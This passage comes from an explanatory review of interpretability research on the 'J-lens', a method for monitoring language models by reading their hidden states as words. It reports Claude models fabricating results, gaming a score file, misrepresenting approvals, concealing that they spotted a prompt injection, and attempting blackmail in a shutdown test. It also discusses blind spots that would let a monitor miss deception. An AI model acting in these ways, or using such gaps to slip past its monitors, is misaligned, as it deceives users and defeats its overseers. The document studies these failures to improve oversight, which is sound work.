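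The most realistic method included the quirk in the data for a normal training stage instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. The resulting models were often among the hardest to read, although the logit lens did well on the Italian food version. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read. A separate reader trained to describe hidden states identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1 percent in directly trained models, and both lenses showed a similar drop on the imitators tested. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found.

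These models had about a billion parameters and quirks that nobody would bother to hide, so we can't infer much about Claude from the exact figures. But the figures do suggest that a clear readout from one model organism can't be used to estimate how often a lens would reveal a similar objective that arose on its own. Most of the better results also came from comparing a model with an earlier version without the quirk, which an overseer may not have.

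### What researchers found in audits of Claude

Nobody planted the misbehavior in the production models that Gurnee and colleagues examined, so the worry about narrow fine-tuning does not apply. In the session where Claude Opus 4.6 passed off its own bug as a discovery, "fake" appeared at the word "add" and persisted while the model wavered between going through with the fabrication and making another honest attempt. In a different audit, the same model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that stored the score. The J-lens gave "manipulation" while the model typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, perhaps because the numbers had to look plausible.

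Two further cases from Opus 4.6 show how much the surrounding text matters. In one, the model had a subagent approve an action and then presented the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the projections as the model wrote the message. In the other, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model silently replaced it with the correct one. "Secret" appeared right after the wrong value. But "hiding" appeared before the tool returned anything, so a keyword monitor would have raised an alarm before the model had anything to conceal. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this early appearance to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

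In the prompt injection case, an auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it and returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Inside these results, the lens gave "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model then said nothing about the results and reported research progress that it had made up. When the auditor asked whether it had seen the results, the lens gave "honest", "truth" and "disclosure". The lens revealed that the model had recognized the trick, which it concealed in its answer.

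Researchers picked these cases by hand, as they did the blackmail scenario, and read them knowing what the model had done. The cases show that the J-lens can be informative when a production model misbehaves, but not how many similar episodes leave no trace in the readout or how often "fraud" appears in sessions where nothing is wrong.

A small experiment with an automated auditor avoids some of this hindsight. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. The agent chose which positions to inspect and saw the top 25 J-lens words at a single layer. On four transcripts it did about as well as an agent equipped with a natural language autoencoder, even though the correct answers were based on that autoencoder's findings. In another transcript, a reward function favored even numbers, and the model answered 42 when the user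 asked for an odd number. The J-lens agent scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript, while the autoencoder agent scored 10. The J-lens agent had seen the words "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" and judged them suggestive but inconclusive, though someone who already knew what had happened would probably have found them convincing.

### An objection that appears only in the readout

A more controlled experiment tested opinions that the model holds but doesn't defend. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make choices with no agreed right answer, such as between better animal welfare and lower food prices. Where it had a clear preference, they started its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the J-lens showed "BUT".

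Three controls help identify what "BUT" responds to. In the first, the reply began with the option the model actually preferred. In the second, it stated a false fact, such as the wrong capital of a country. In the third, it gave another person an implausible preference, such as a campaigner against high living costs who chooses to raise food prices. "BUT" was much weaker in all three. Words like "despite" and "although" were less specific, because they also appeared after false facts and implausible preferences.

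An overseer would have learned almost nothing from the transcript. In 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11 percent it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. But after false facts and implausible preferences, it argued for the given statement only 3 percent of the time. So the lens detected a conflict that did not show in the text, and it did so across a whole set of prompts with proper comparisons.

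The experiment doesn't show whether "BUT" affects anything the model does. Testing that would take an intervention, such as removing the word's J-lens vector. The word would also be hard to use as an alarm, since any text leading up to a caveat might produce it. And it appeared because someone else had forced the choice. A model that pursues a hidden objective of its own is choosing what it prefers, so it may have no objection for the lens to show.

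## Processing that produces no readable word

The "BUT" in Claude's readout has no demonstrated effect on behavior. The opposite case, in which information affects the model's behavior but no word for it appears, is worse for a monitor. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments on both cases, involving the language of a passage, the length of its lines and its grammar. These experiments are the strongest evidence so far of blind spots in the J-lens.

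### The language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues used eight prose passages, each in a language that was obvious from the text but that the text never named. They gave the model several tasks on each passage. They then repeated the tasks while swapping the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language, at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage and a swap to French:

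| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

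Across all eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language on essentially every trial, but it had little effect on the continuation or on the detection of a foreign sentence.

The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all of these tasks, so its appearance didn't show whether the model was using it.

The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the hidden states over the passage could still encode "Spanish". The model could have used those states to continue the text, and it may have detected the French sentence while processing the passage. The experiment therefore shows that these two tasks don't depend on "Spanish" being encoded at the question, but they may still depend on it being encoded earlier in the text.

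### The length of a line

In the second experiment, the researchers made the swap at every position. They used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length and set three tasks: continue the passage, state how many characters a line has, or give the first letter of that number. The swap turned every count in the forties into the matching count in the sixties. In one passage, the results were:

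| Task | Number words in the readout | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | line breaks stayed in place |
| State the count | at 20 positions | "46" became "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | at more than 20 positions | "F" became "S" |

Across all eleven passages, almost no numbers appeared while the model continued the text. They appeared most often in the first-letter task, where the model never had to write a number but had to hold one to work out the letter.

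"None" here means that no two-digit number or number word reached the top three, so the count could have missed a weaker trace. The unchanged line breaks are also less informative than they seem, because swapping a concept that the lens barely detects changes almost nothing. The model's ability to break lines at the right column is better evidence, because it requires tracking line length in some form, and the J-lens didn't show that length as a number.

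A method that takes more compute may also miss this processing. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, an informal replication on Llama 3.3 70B, includes a preliminary test of a natural language autoencoder on line counting. The autoencoder never gave the exact count and produced only vague descriptions of the situation.

An overseer may see an intermediate result without seeing how the model computed it. For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, so the model evidently used the 21. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space.

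### Grammar, dialect and tone

In the third experiment, the researchers gave the model the same short passage after one of two questions. For one question, the model had to predict the next word, which requires sensitivity to some property of the text, such as its tense. For the other, it had to name that property. The researchers counted the positions in the passage at which the property's name reached the top ten.

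In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, the model gave "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. "Past" also appeared only when the question was about when the events took place. Four more passages tested British spelling, register, tone and grammatical number. The property's name appeared at few or no positions when the model was asked to predict the next word, and at several when it was asked about the property. The predicted words fitted the property every time. For example, the model continued a British passage with "colour".

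Six examples don't establish how often this happens, and a model might write "colour" only because similar texts do, without any general representation of British English. But a related test supports the claim that such representations exist outside the J-space. The researchers trained probes to detect properties such as tense and programming language, then removed the part of each probe that J-lens vectors could express. Past-tense sentences still raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

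Something similar may have happened in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied entirely in Russian. According to a natural language autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt. At the layer the auditing agent could read, the J-lens showed no specifically Russian words before "vodka". If the autoencoder was right, the lens failed to show early signs of the unrequested switch to Russian.

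### How much of the hidden state has no word

Most of what a model represents seems to be outside the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in hidden states, and no more than about 15 percent of SAE features passed a test for readable content.

For that test, Gurnee and colleagues put each feature's direction through the J-lens, which gives a score s for every token. They then measured how far a few tokens stood out from the rest, using the excess kurtosis:

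κ = E[(s − mean(s))⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. κ is zero if the scores follow a normal distribution, and a few very high scores make it large. One feature with a κ of 20.9 had "limits" and "limit" among its top tokens and responded to phrases such as "strictly positive". A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop had a κ of 0.3, and its top tokens had nothing to do with loops. The researchers left out features that mainly make the model write a particular next token, because these also have a high κ.

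The 15 percent depends on the cutoff for κ and on how well the SAE divides up the hidden state. A feature for an abstract concept could also fail the cutoff because its meaning is spread over many tokens. The researchers say that the features with low κ are mostly for grammar and bookkeeping. That is reassuring, but an overseer needs to know how many of these features are for concealment or manipulation, and the researchers don't count them.

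A share of variance measures how much the numbers in a hidden state move, which can differ greatly from how much they matter. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 3 or −3, depending on some detail of grammar, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the model intends to refuse. Each value is equally likely and the two numbers are independent, so their variances are 9 and 1, and the second holds 10 percent of the total. If later layers compute the score of "Sorry" as

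0.1 × first + 5 × second

then the second number accounts for 99.6 percent of the variance in that score.

Real models similarly seem to amplify the J-space more than other directions. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions of the same length. If 10 percent of the variance were in directions with a tenfold gain and the rest in directions with a gain of 1, the first group would supply about 92 percent of the variance in the block's output. This estimate is rough because the researchers fed in one direction at a time, and a feed-forward block may respond differently to a whole hidden state. But it fits the earlier finding that the small readable part of a concept vector produces most of the effect of a swap.

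The other 90 percent still affects the model's output. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* divided concept vectors into a part inside the strongest directions of the Jacobian and a part outside them, then added each part to Llama's hidden states. On neutral text, the outside part raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 units, at least an 800,000-fold increase in probability. Llama never named the concept when asked about the injected thought, but the autoencoder named it every time.

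The author got this result only after moving the boundary. At 200 directions, which held 6.1 percent of the variance, the model had named the outside part about half the time and the inside part never. At 2,000 directions, it named the inside part 80 percent of the time and the outside part never. Because the author chose the boundary that gave the expected result, the result is weak evidence that the boundary is real. The difference between the two results does show that an overseer can't use a figure of 6 percent to determine where the reportable content ends. The post also tested what the model could report, not what the J-lens showed, so the lens may have revealed more of the outside part than the model could report.

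### What survives when the J-space is removed

To find out which abilities need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed much of its content from Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each position, over a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the hidden state's component along each to zero. They spared the tokens that the intact model ranked among its ten likeliest next tokens, so that the removal would affect its reasoning and not its ability to write the answer. They ran fourteen tasks:

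| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even over the widest range of layers | multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a text, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | multi-step facts, analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |
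| Much less damage with written reasoning than without it | school mathematics problems, tested both ways |

The widest removal cut accuracy on multi-step facts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Most of those changes came where the model needed to infer something about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Its continuations there were still fluent but more generic.

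Performance held up on knowledge questions that came with answer options but fell sharply on trivia questions without them. Without the J-space, the model may recognize an answer more easily than it can produce one. Longer answers also give errors more chances to build up, but this can't fully explain the results, because multi-step facts need only a short answer and mathematics with written reasoning needs a long one.

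The tasks the model could still do after the removal may use some readable content. The J-space typically holds about 25 active vectors, and the researchers removed ten. They also didn't remove vectors for likely next tokens, and in a sentiment task "positive" may be both the answer and the concept the model needs. So the experiment is good evidence that multi-step inference depends on the J-space, but weaker evidence that classification doesn't.

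Written reasoning helps because it moves intermediate results out of the hidden state. To answer "(4+17)*2+7=" without writing any steps, the model has to hold 21 and then 42 while it computes. If it writes "21" first, it can read the number back as an ordinary token, and the next step is a single multiplication. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda adds that a model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so writing gives it more sequential steps, and the hardest tasks push it to write out its reasoning.

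This is partly good news for an overseer, because a step that no longer needs the J-space may appear in the transcript. But Nanda expects more capable models to do more within a single pass through their layers, and the steps done this way could include the most worrying ones.

### Could a harmful habit leave no word?

Gurnee and colleagues warn, based on these results, that a harmful routine might produce no readable word. If a model can track line lengths automatically without any number appearing in the readout, enough training might let it deceive users without "deceive" or "hidden" appearing there.

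Their experiments show such routines for line lengths, languages and grammar, but not for deception. Practically every sentence in the training data trains a model on grammar, while a habit of deceiving users would probably get far less training. Deception may also depend more on the circumstances, such as what the user already knows. Nobody seems to have trained a model on a harmful behavior for longer and longer and checked whether the readable words that reveal it fade.

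The term "automatic" can also make the argument look stronger than it is. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. An automatic harmful behavior would then bypass the J-space by definition, and the argument couldn't be used to tell which behaviors become automatic. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given computation will use the J-space.

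The little evidence on trained behavior is mixed. In the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, the deception words became more frequent with practice, so at least that much practice didn't hide them. But the readability of the harmless quirks that Szablewski and colleagues studied depended heavily on the training method.

*A topic detector, not a lie detector* comes closest to a direct test of concealment. It used 95 prompts likely to make a model adjust its answer to fit its guidelines, each paired with a harmless prompt of the same form. For example, it paired a question about whether Taiwan is a sovereign country with the same question about Iceland. The J-lens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97 at proper nouns, but only 0.55 across all token types, which is close to chance. The signal was almost entirely in names like "Taiwan", which anyone can read in the prompt. The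 post concludes that the lens detected the sensitive topic rather than the concealment.

That is consistent with a practiced routine that produces no readable word, but there are other explanations. The model may have learned an evasive answer and have no other answer to conceal. Or it may represent the concealment in a way that no single token in the vocabulary expresses. A better comparison would keep the topic the same and vary only whether the model conceals what it knows.

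*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to this by first checking that a model knows what the other party is entitled to. It then applies the J-lens to two models under an explicit deceptive framing, to see whether information about the entitlement remains readable. The paper calls this analysis exploratory and warns against treating the readouts as measures of belief or intention. The test also can't show what a trained habit of lying would leave in the readout, because it covers only lying on instruction in a single turn.

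### Why a new plan is harder to hide

Even if habits can bypass the J-space, a complex plan for an unfamiliar situation probably can't bypass it entirely. Nanda's reason is that a model working in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many parts of the model need to read a result, it is efficient to store it in one consistent direction. A result that only one part writes and only one other part reads doesn't need a shared direction. A habit could work through such a private connection, but a new plan has to combine information in ways that training hasn't prepared the model for.

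Multi-step inference collapses without the J-space, which supports this. So does an experiment on avoiding a word, a task closer to concealment. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country the sentence was about or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" between 38 and 54 percent of the model's depth barely changed its ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Removing the vector for another country had a much smaller effect.

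The model seems to need a word in readable form to follow a new instruction to avoid it. A model that decides to withhold something from a user may need the same. The comparison is limited because the instruction was stated openly, the forbidden answer was a single word, and the model had not been trained to hide it. The Taboo models were trained to hide a secret word, and when prompts demanded that word, the logit lens rarely helped to find it.

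A new plan can also include routine steps. A model might need the J-space to decide to mislead a user, then write the misleading text as automatically as it continues a Spanish passage. The readout might show a revealing word only at the moment of the decision, so a monitor that samples only a few positions could miss it.

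## How instructions and further training change the readout

An overseer fits a lens to one version of a model and uses that version's transcripts to choose which words to watch and what thresholds to set. Later, users give the model untested instructions, and its developer may train it further. If "unsafe" then starts to appear twice as often in the readout, the cause could be the new instructions, a change in the model, or a lens that no longer fits the model.

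The toy model shows how a lens can start misreading hidden states without any change in the model's behavior. The middle layer stores "lie" as (0,2), the later layers rotate this by 90 degrees to (−2,0), and a lens with the same rotation reads it correctly. Suppose further training moves the stored state to (2,0), and the later layers learn to rotate it by 180 degrees instead. The model writes "lie" as often as before, but the old lens turns (2,0) into (0,2) and shows "dog".

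### Telling a model what to think about

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports what happens when the instruction changes. The researchers counted how often the topic ranked first at any layer and any position in the copied sentence:

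| Prompt | How often the topic appeared |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the topic | almost never |
| Tells the model to concentrate on it | on most trials |
| Mentions it without any instruction | slightly less often |
| Forbids the model to think about it | about as often as with a mention |
| Calls it irrelevant to the task | well below a mention, but above zero |

The pattern was similar when the model had a sum to work out instead of a topic. Gurnee and colleagues compare the failed prohibition to the "white bear" effect in people, who tend to think of a white bear when told not to.

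A word can therefore appear in the readout just because somebody mentioned it. Developers often give models standing instructions such as "never deceive the user". If the result extends to words like "deceive", such an instruction could raise the monitor's score in every conversation. An overseer can check this by running the same conversations with and without the instruction.

Searching the prompt for the watched word won't catch every case, because related words also appear in the readout. In another experiment, the model read a list of 80 animals. After it had read the first few, nearly all 80 ranked in the top 25 at some layer, including animals it hadn't reached yet. A prompt that mentions fraud might similarly put "fake" and "trick" in the readout.

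The result for irrelevant topics suggests that models have some control over what the lens shows, which is a concern if a model could use it to hide a plan. But here the prompt itself called the topic irrelevant, and the model had no reason to hide anything. It may have paid less attention to that text rather than deliberately clearing the topic from its hidden states. The control was also incomplete, since the topic still appeared more often than when the prompt didn't mention it.

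The readout can vary with an instruction's wording, even when the task is the same. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to track line length silently, between 14 and 56 percent of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the phrasing. A monitoring threshold chosen for one phrasing may therefore not work for another.

A second task can also affect where a topic appears. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals at once, the two topics shared positions about as often as chance would predict. When it had to think about a topic and calculate a sum, the two mostly appeared at different positions. Where one was in the top ten, the other was also in the top ten only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a shuffled control. Both usually still appeared somewhere in the response, so a monitor that reads every position would miss little. A monitor that samples a single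 position could miss the topic because the model was calculating there.

The readout can also reflect something the model is only imagining. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, and did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capitalization. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the readout by several standard deviations. But it barely changed the output of a probe that detected the property outside the J-space, while text that really had the property changed that output by three to six standard deviations.

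Such a probe could help an overseer distinguish real properties of a text from imagined ones. It is less clear whether the probe could distinguish a real plan to deceive from a fictional one, because the experiment covered only properties that are easy to check in the text.

### What assistant training adds

A developer first trains a base model to continue text and then trains it further to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a production model from before and after this second stage. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. They read the lens at the word "is" in this remark, before the user had asked for anything:

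| Model | Words at 1,000 mg | Words at 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| Assistant | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

The assistant's words changed with the dose, so they weren't just a response to the name of the drug.

Three small sets of prompts gave similar results. In ten prompts, the user casually described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. In nine, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. In seven, the model had to choose an item but not reveal it yet. During the user's message, words for the assistant's reaction or choice tended to rank high only after assistant training. During the answer, they ranked high both before and after that training. The lens could therefore read these words in the base model, so a poor fit to that model is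 unlikely to explain why they were missing during the user's message.

This helps a monitor because the readout can show the model's assessment of a request before the model starts to answer. But the overseer has to interpret the words differently after assistant training. "Dangerous" at a token in the user's message may mean that the model has detected a danger, as a safe assistant should. An alarm that treats the word as evidence of a dangerous model would go off falsely in those cases.

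Assistant training also adds words to the readout that seem to describe the model's own conduct. When the assistant played one of 40 characters, or continued a conversation in which it had gradually drifted out of its usual role, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high just before its reply. Neither word ranked high in the base model on the same transcripts.

When prompts told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93 percent of trials in the assistant and 17 percent in the base model. "Damn" reached the top five on 82 percent of trials in the assistant and 30 percent in the base model. Neither kind of word appeared when the prompts told the model to think about the topic.

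Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret words such as "damn" in the readout as the model registering that it has failed to suppress a thought. They acknowledge that the instruction to suppress it might produce these words on its own. The data can't easily settle this, because the topic appeared on nearly every trial, leaving almost no successful suppressions for comparison. An overseer shouldn't yet treat "damn" as a sign that the model knows it has done something wrong.

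### Training on reflections that nobody requests

If a model reasons with words it might say, changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had the model start on each of 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's written guide to how Claude should behave. In one example, the model had replaced a function with a line that silenced a failing test, and it called this deceptive in its reflection. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection from the task and the question alone. They never trained it on better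 behavior in the task.

The model took two tests without being asked to reflect. In the first, it had to write a progress report on each of 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one. The dishonesty score ranged from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. In the second, the model played 100 roles, each a job with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees. The deception score was 0 for refusing and telling the user, and 1 for following the instruction.

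Before the model answered these prompts, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readout than before training. To test whether such words mattered, the researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for 176 of them on the first benchmark and 63 on the second:

| Model | Dishonesty score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
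| Trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the dishonesty benchmark, ablation removed most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on these vectors.

The deception result is harder to interpret because ablation made the original model worse too. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the original before ablation and 0.25 lower after it. If ablation has a similar general effect on both models, about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the 63 words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this part may work through other words or through changes the lens doesn't capture.

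Training can therefore change the readout and the behavior together, and here both improved. But "honest" in the readout doesn't prove that the model is honest, because the training text was full of such words. The same problem arose with the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, whose readout contained deception words after it had only read about cheating. A useful control would train a model on reflections that use the same ethical vocabulary but excuse the bad behavior. If "honest" appeared just as often while the misbehavior scores stayed high, the word would be a poor indicator of behavior.

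*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that training can remove a hidden behavior's traces from readouts on ordinary text while leaving the behavior intact.

### Using an old lens on a new checkpoint

Developers save many versions, or checkpoints, of a model during training, so fitting a lens only once would be convenient. The first tests were encouraging. Belrose and colleagues trained one tuned lens on LLaMA 13B, an open base model, and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. They used both lenses to read Vicuna, each with Vicuna's output matrix. On general text, the LLaMA lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's. On conversations, there was no significant difference.

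This is a good result for predicting the output, but it doesn't show that intermediate concepts or signs of deception would transfer equally well, and it covers only one pair of models.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a serious failure in a later test of the J-lens. The test used Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from three successive stages of assistant training: imitation of good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton applied a J-lens fitted on the base model to all three checkpoints as they wrote out additions step by step.

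In a step such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10", the lens should show "1" just before the carried digit and "10" just before the result. Dalton decoded each state twice with the same J-lens matrix, once with the checkpoint's own final normalization and output matrix and once with the base model's. The table gives the correct number's median rank over 30 such steps at a late layer:

| Training stage | Carried digit, own output step | Carried digit, base output step | Result, own output step | Result, base output step |
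|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preferences | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When the base model's lens was paired with the checkpoint's own output step, a monitor that read the top 25 words would usually have missed the carried digit. The hidden state still held the digit in a form that the base model's lens and output step could read together. The pairing that missed the carried digit worked well just before the result, so an overseer who tested only results would have thought that the lens transferred perfectly.

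This seems to conflict with the tuned lens result, where the base model's maps worked with the chat model's output matrix, but the two tests used different lenses, training and measures. The tuned lens result was an average over ordinary text, which can hide failures at a few positions, while Dalton chose steps where the carry strongly affected the model's later predictions. Both tests also covered only words the model was about to write, so they don't show what happens to concepts it leaves unstated.

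Keeping the base model's output step also ensures that any change in the readout comes from the hidden states. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses the base model's lens and output step as a fixed standard for every fine-tuned version. Decoding the changes in a model's weights with a refined J-lens placed a word related to the planted behavior in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In one of these, a harmless control model gave an equally strong result.

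However, a fixed standard misses changes in how the model turns hidden states into words. If training changed the toy model's output matrix so that (0,2) produced "cat", the old output step would still show "dog".

Dalton didn't refit the lens at each stage, so the results don't show whether refitting would have solved the problem. Refitting would still be a sensible precaution, since even ten prompts gave a useful J-lens for Claude. An overseer can also keep the old lens and apply both to the same hidden states. If the two readouts differ, the choice of lens explains at least part of the change. The overseer can then test both lenses on prompts with known intermediate concepts to see which to trust.

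Thresholds also need checking, because they can fail without any retraining. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-32B that separates its usual assistant behavior from role play. They used a threshold set on English text, and a safety method would push the model back toward its assistant role when it fell below that threshold. The model's ordinary state was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages tested. A lens threshold set on English transcripts could fail in the same way, although the direction in this study isn't a lens readout.

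## Evaluation awareness, attack detection and false alarms

To turn a readout into an alarm, an overseer has to set a threshold and decide which positions and layers to read, which words to count, and what to do with high-scoring cases. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* covers most of these choices for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that someone is testing it.

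### From a readout to an alarm

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Opus 4.6 at the start of each of the model's turns, after it had read the latest message but before it began its reply. At every middle layer where the lens gives meaningful words, they compared the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" with that of the hundred unrelated words. They then averaged the differences over these layers.

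Subtracting the unrelated words has a useful side effect. A word's log-probability is its raw score, s, minus log Z, where Z is the total that softmax divides by. Z is the same for every word in a readout, so it cancels out:

score = mean(s_test) − mean(s_control)

Suppose the two test words have raw scores of 6 and 4, and the control words average 2. The result is 5 − 2 = 3, even if an unrelated word like "the" has a raw score of 20 and takes almost all the probability. In that case, a monitor that used only the probability of "fictional" would give a reading near zero.

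Each raw score is the dot product of a fixed vector with the normalized hidden state, so the difference between two averages of raw scores is also such a dot product. The researchers had in effect built a probe at each layer without training it on labeled examples. This probe takes little compute to run, but it reduces a whole readout to one number and misses any sign of test awareness that these two words don't capture.

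An overseer needs transcripts with known answers to set a threshold, and other transcripts to test it on. Reading more positions raises the chance of flagging a harmless transcript. With a false positive rate of 1 percent per position, a monitor that reads 50 positions would flag about 40 percent of harmless transcripts if the errors were independent. Errors at neighboring positions probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but an overseer should still measure false alarms per transcript as well as per position.

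High-scoring cases then go to a judge, usually another language model that reads the transcript. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this step because "fictional" could also appear when a user is discussing novels. A judge can easily dismiss such a false alarm, but confirming a correct one is harder because a model that suspects a test without saying so leaves little evidence in the transcript.

### Removing the words for a test

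Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being evaluated in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute that shows why this can mislead. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation spontaneously only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

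Gurnee and colleagues used the blackmail scenario to test whether silent awareness changes what the model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers collected 28 words and word pieces related to tests, such as "fake", "scenario", "mock" and "evalu", that had reached the J-lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of the prompt. They ablated the vectors for these words at every position in the middle layers and ran each version 30 times.

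Without ablation, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and its reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71 percent of them. With ablation, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent), and its reasoning mentioned a test in 3 percent. In most of the other runs with ablation, it still refused because blackmail is wrong. Its good behavior therefore didn't depend entirely on recognizing the test, but the ordinary evaluation made the model look safer than it was without that recognition.

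In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda raises a simpler explanation. Ablating the vector for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write "fictional". The model's later decisions depend partly on the reasoning it has already written, so leaving out "this is clearly a test" could change them, regardless of what the model had recognized without writing it down.

Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning the test led to blackmail 7 percent of the time, about four of those runs should have contained an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. This estimate is rough, because the runs came from only six prompts and those that didn't mention a test may have differed in other ways. A better check would be to stop the model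 from writing the 28 words while leaving its hidden states unchanged. If blackmail rose just as much, the effect would come from the missing text.

### How far to trust the two-word score

The ablation experiment shows what happens when researchers remove test-related words, but not how well a monitor can detect test awareness. To measure detection, Gurnee and colleagues compared the two-word score with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate rebuilding of the hidden state but doesn't explicitly reward readable or true descriptions.

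A language model then grades each description, and the pipeline flags a position if the situation is presented as a test in the description but not in the model's output. The two-word score's AUC of 0.853 measures how well the score separates the 198 flagged positions from the sample of 594 others.

Errors in the labels could make the AUC of 0.853 too low or too high. If 50 of the 198 flags were wrong and the lens scored those positions like ordinary ones, its AUC on the 148 real cases would be about 0.97. But if both tools react to the same misleading feature of the text, 0.853 is too high. Nanda thinks the agreement between the tools supports both methods somewhat, though he expects them to be correlated because both rely on how the model represents words.

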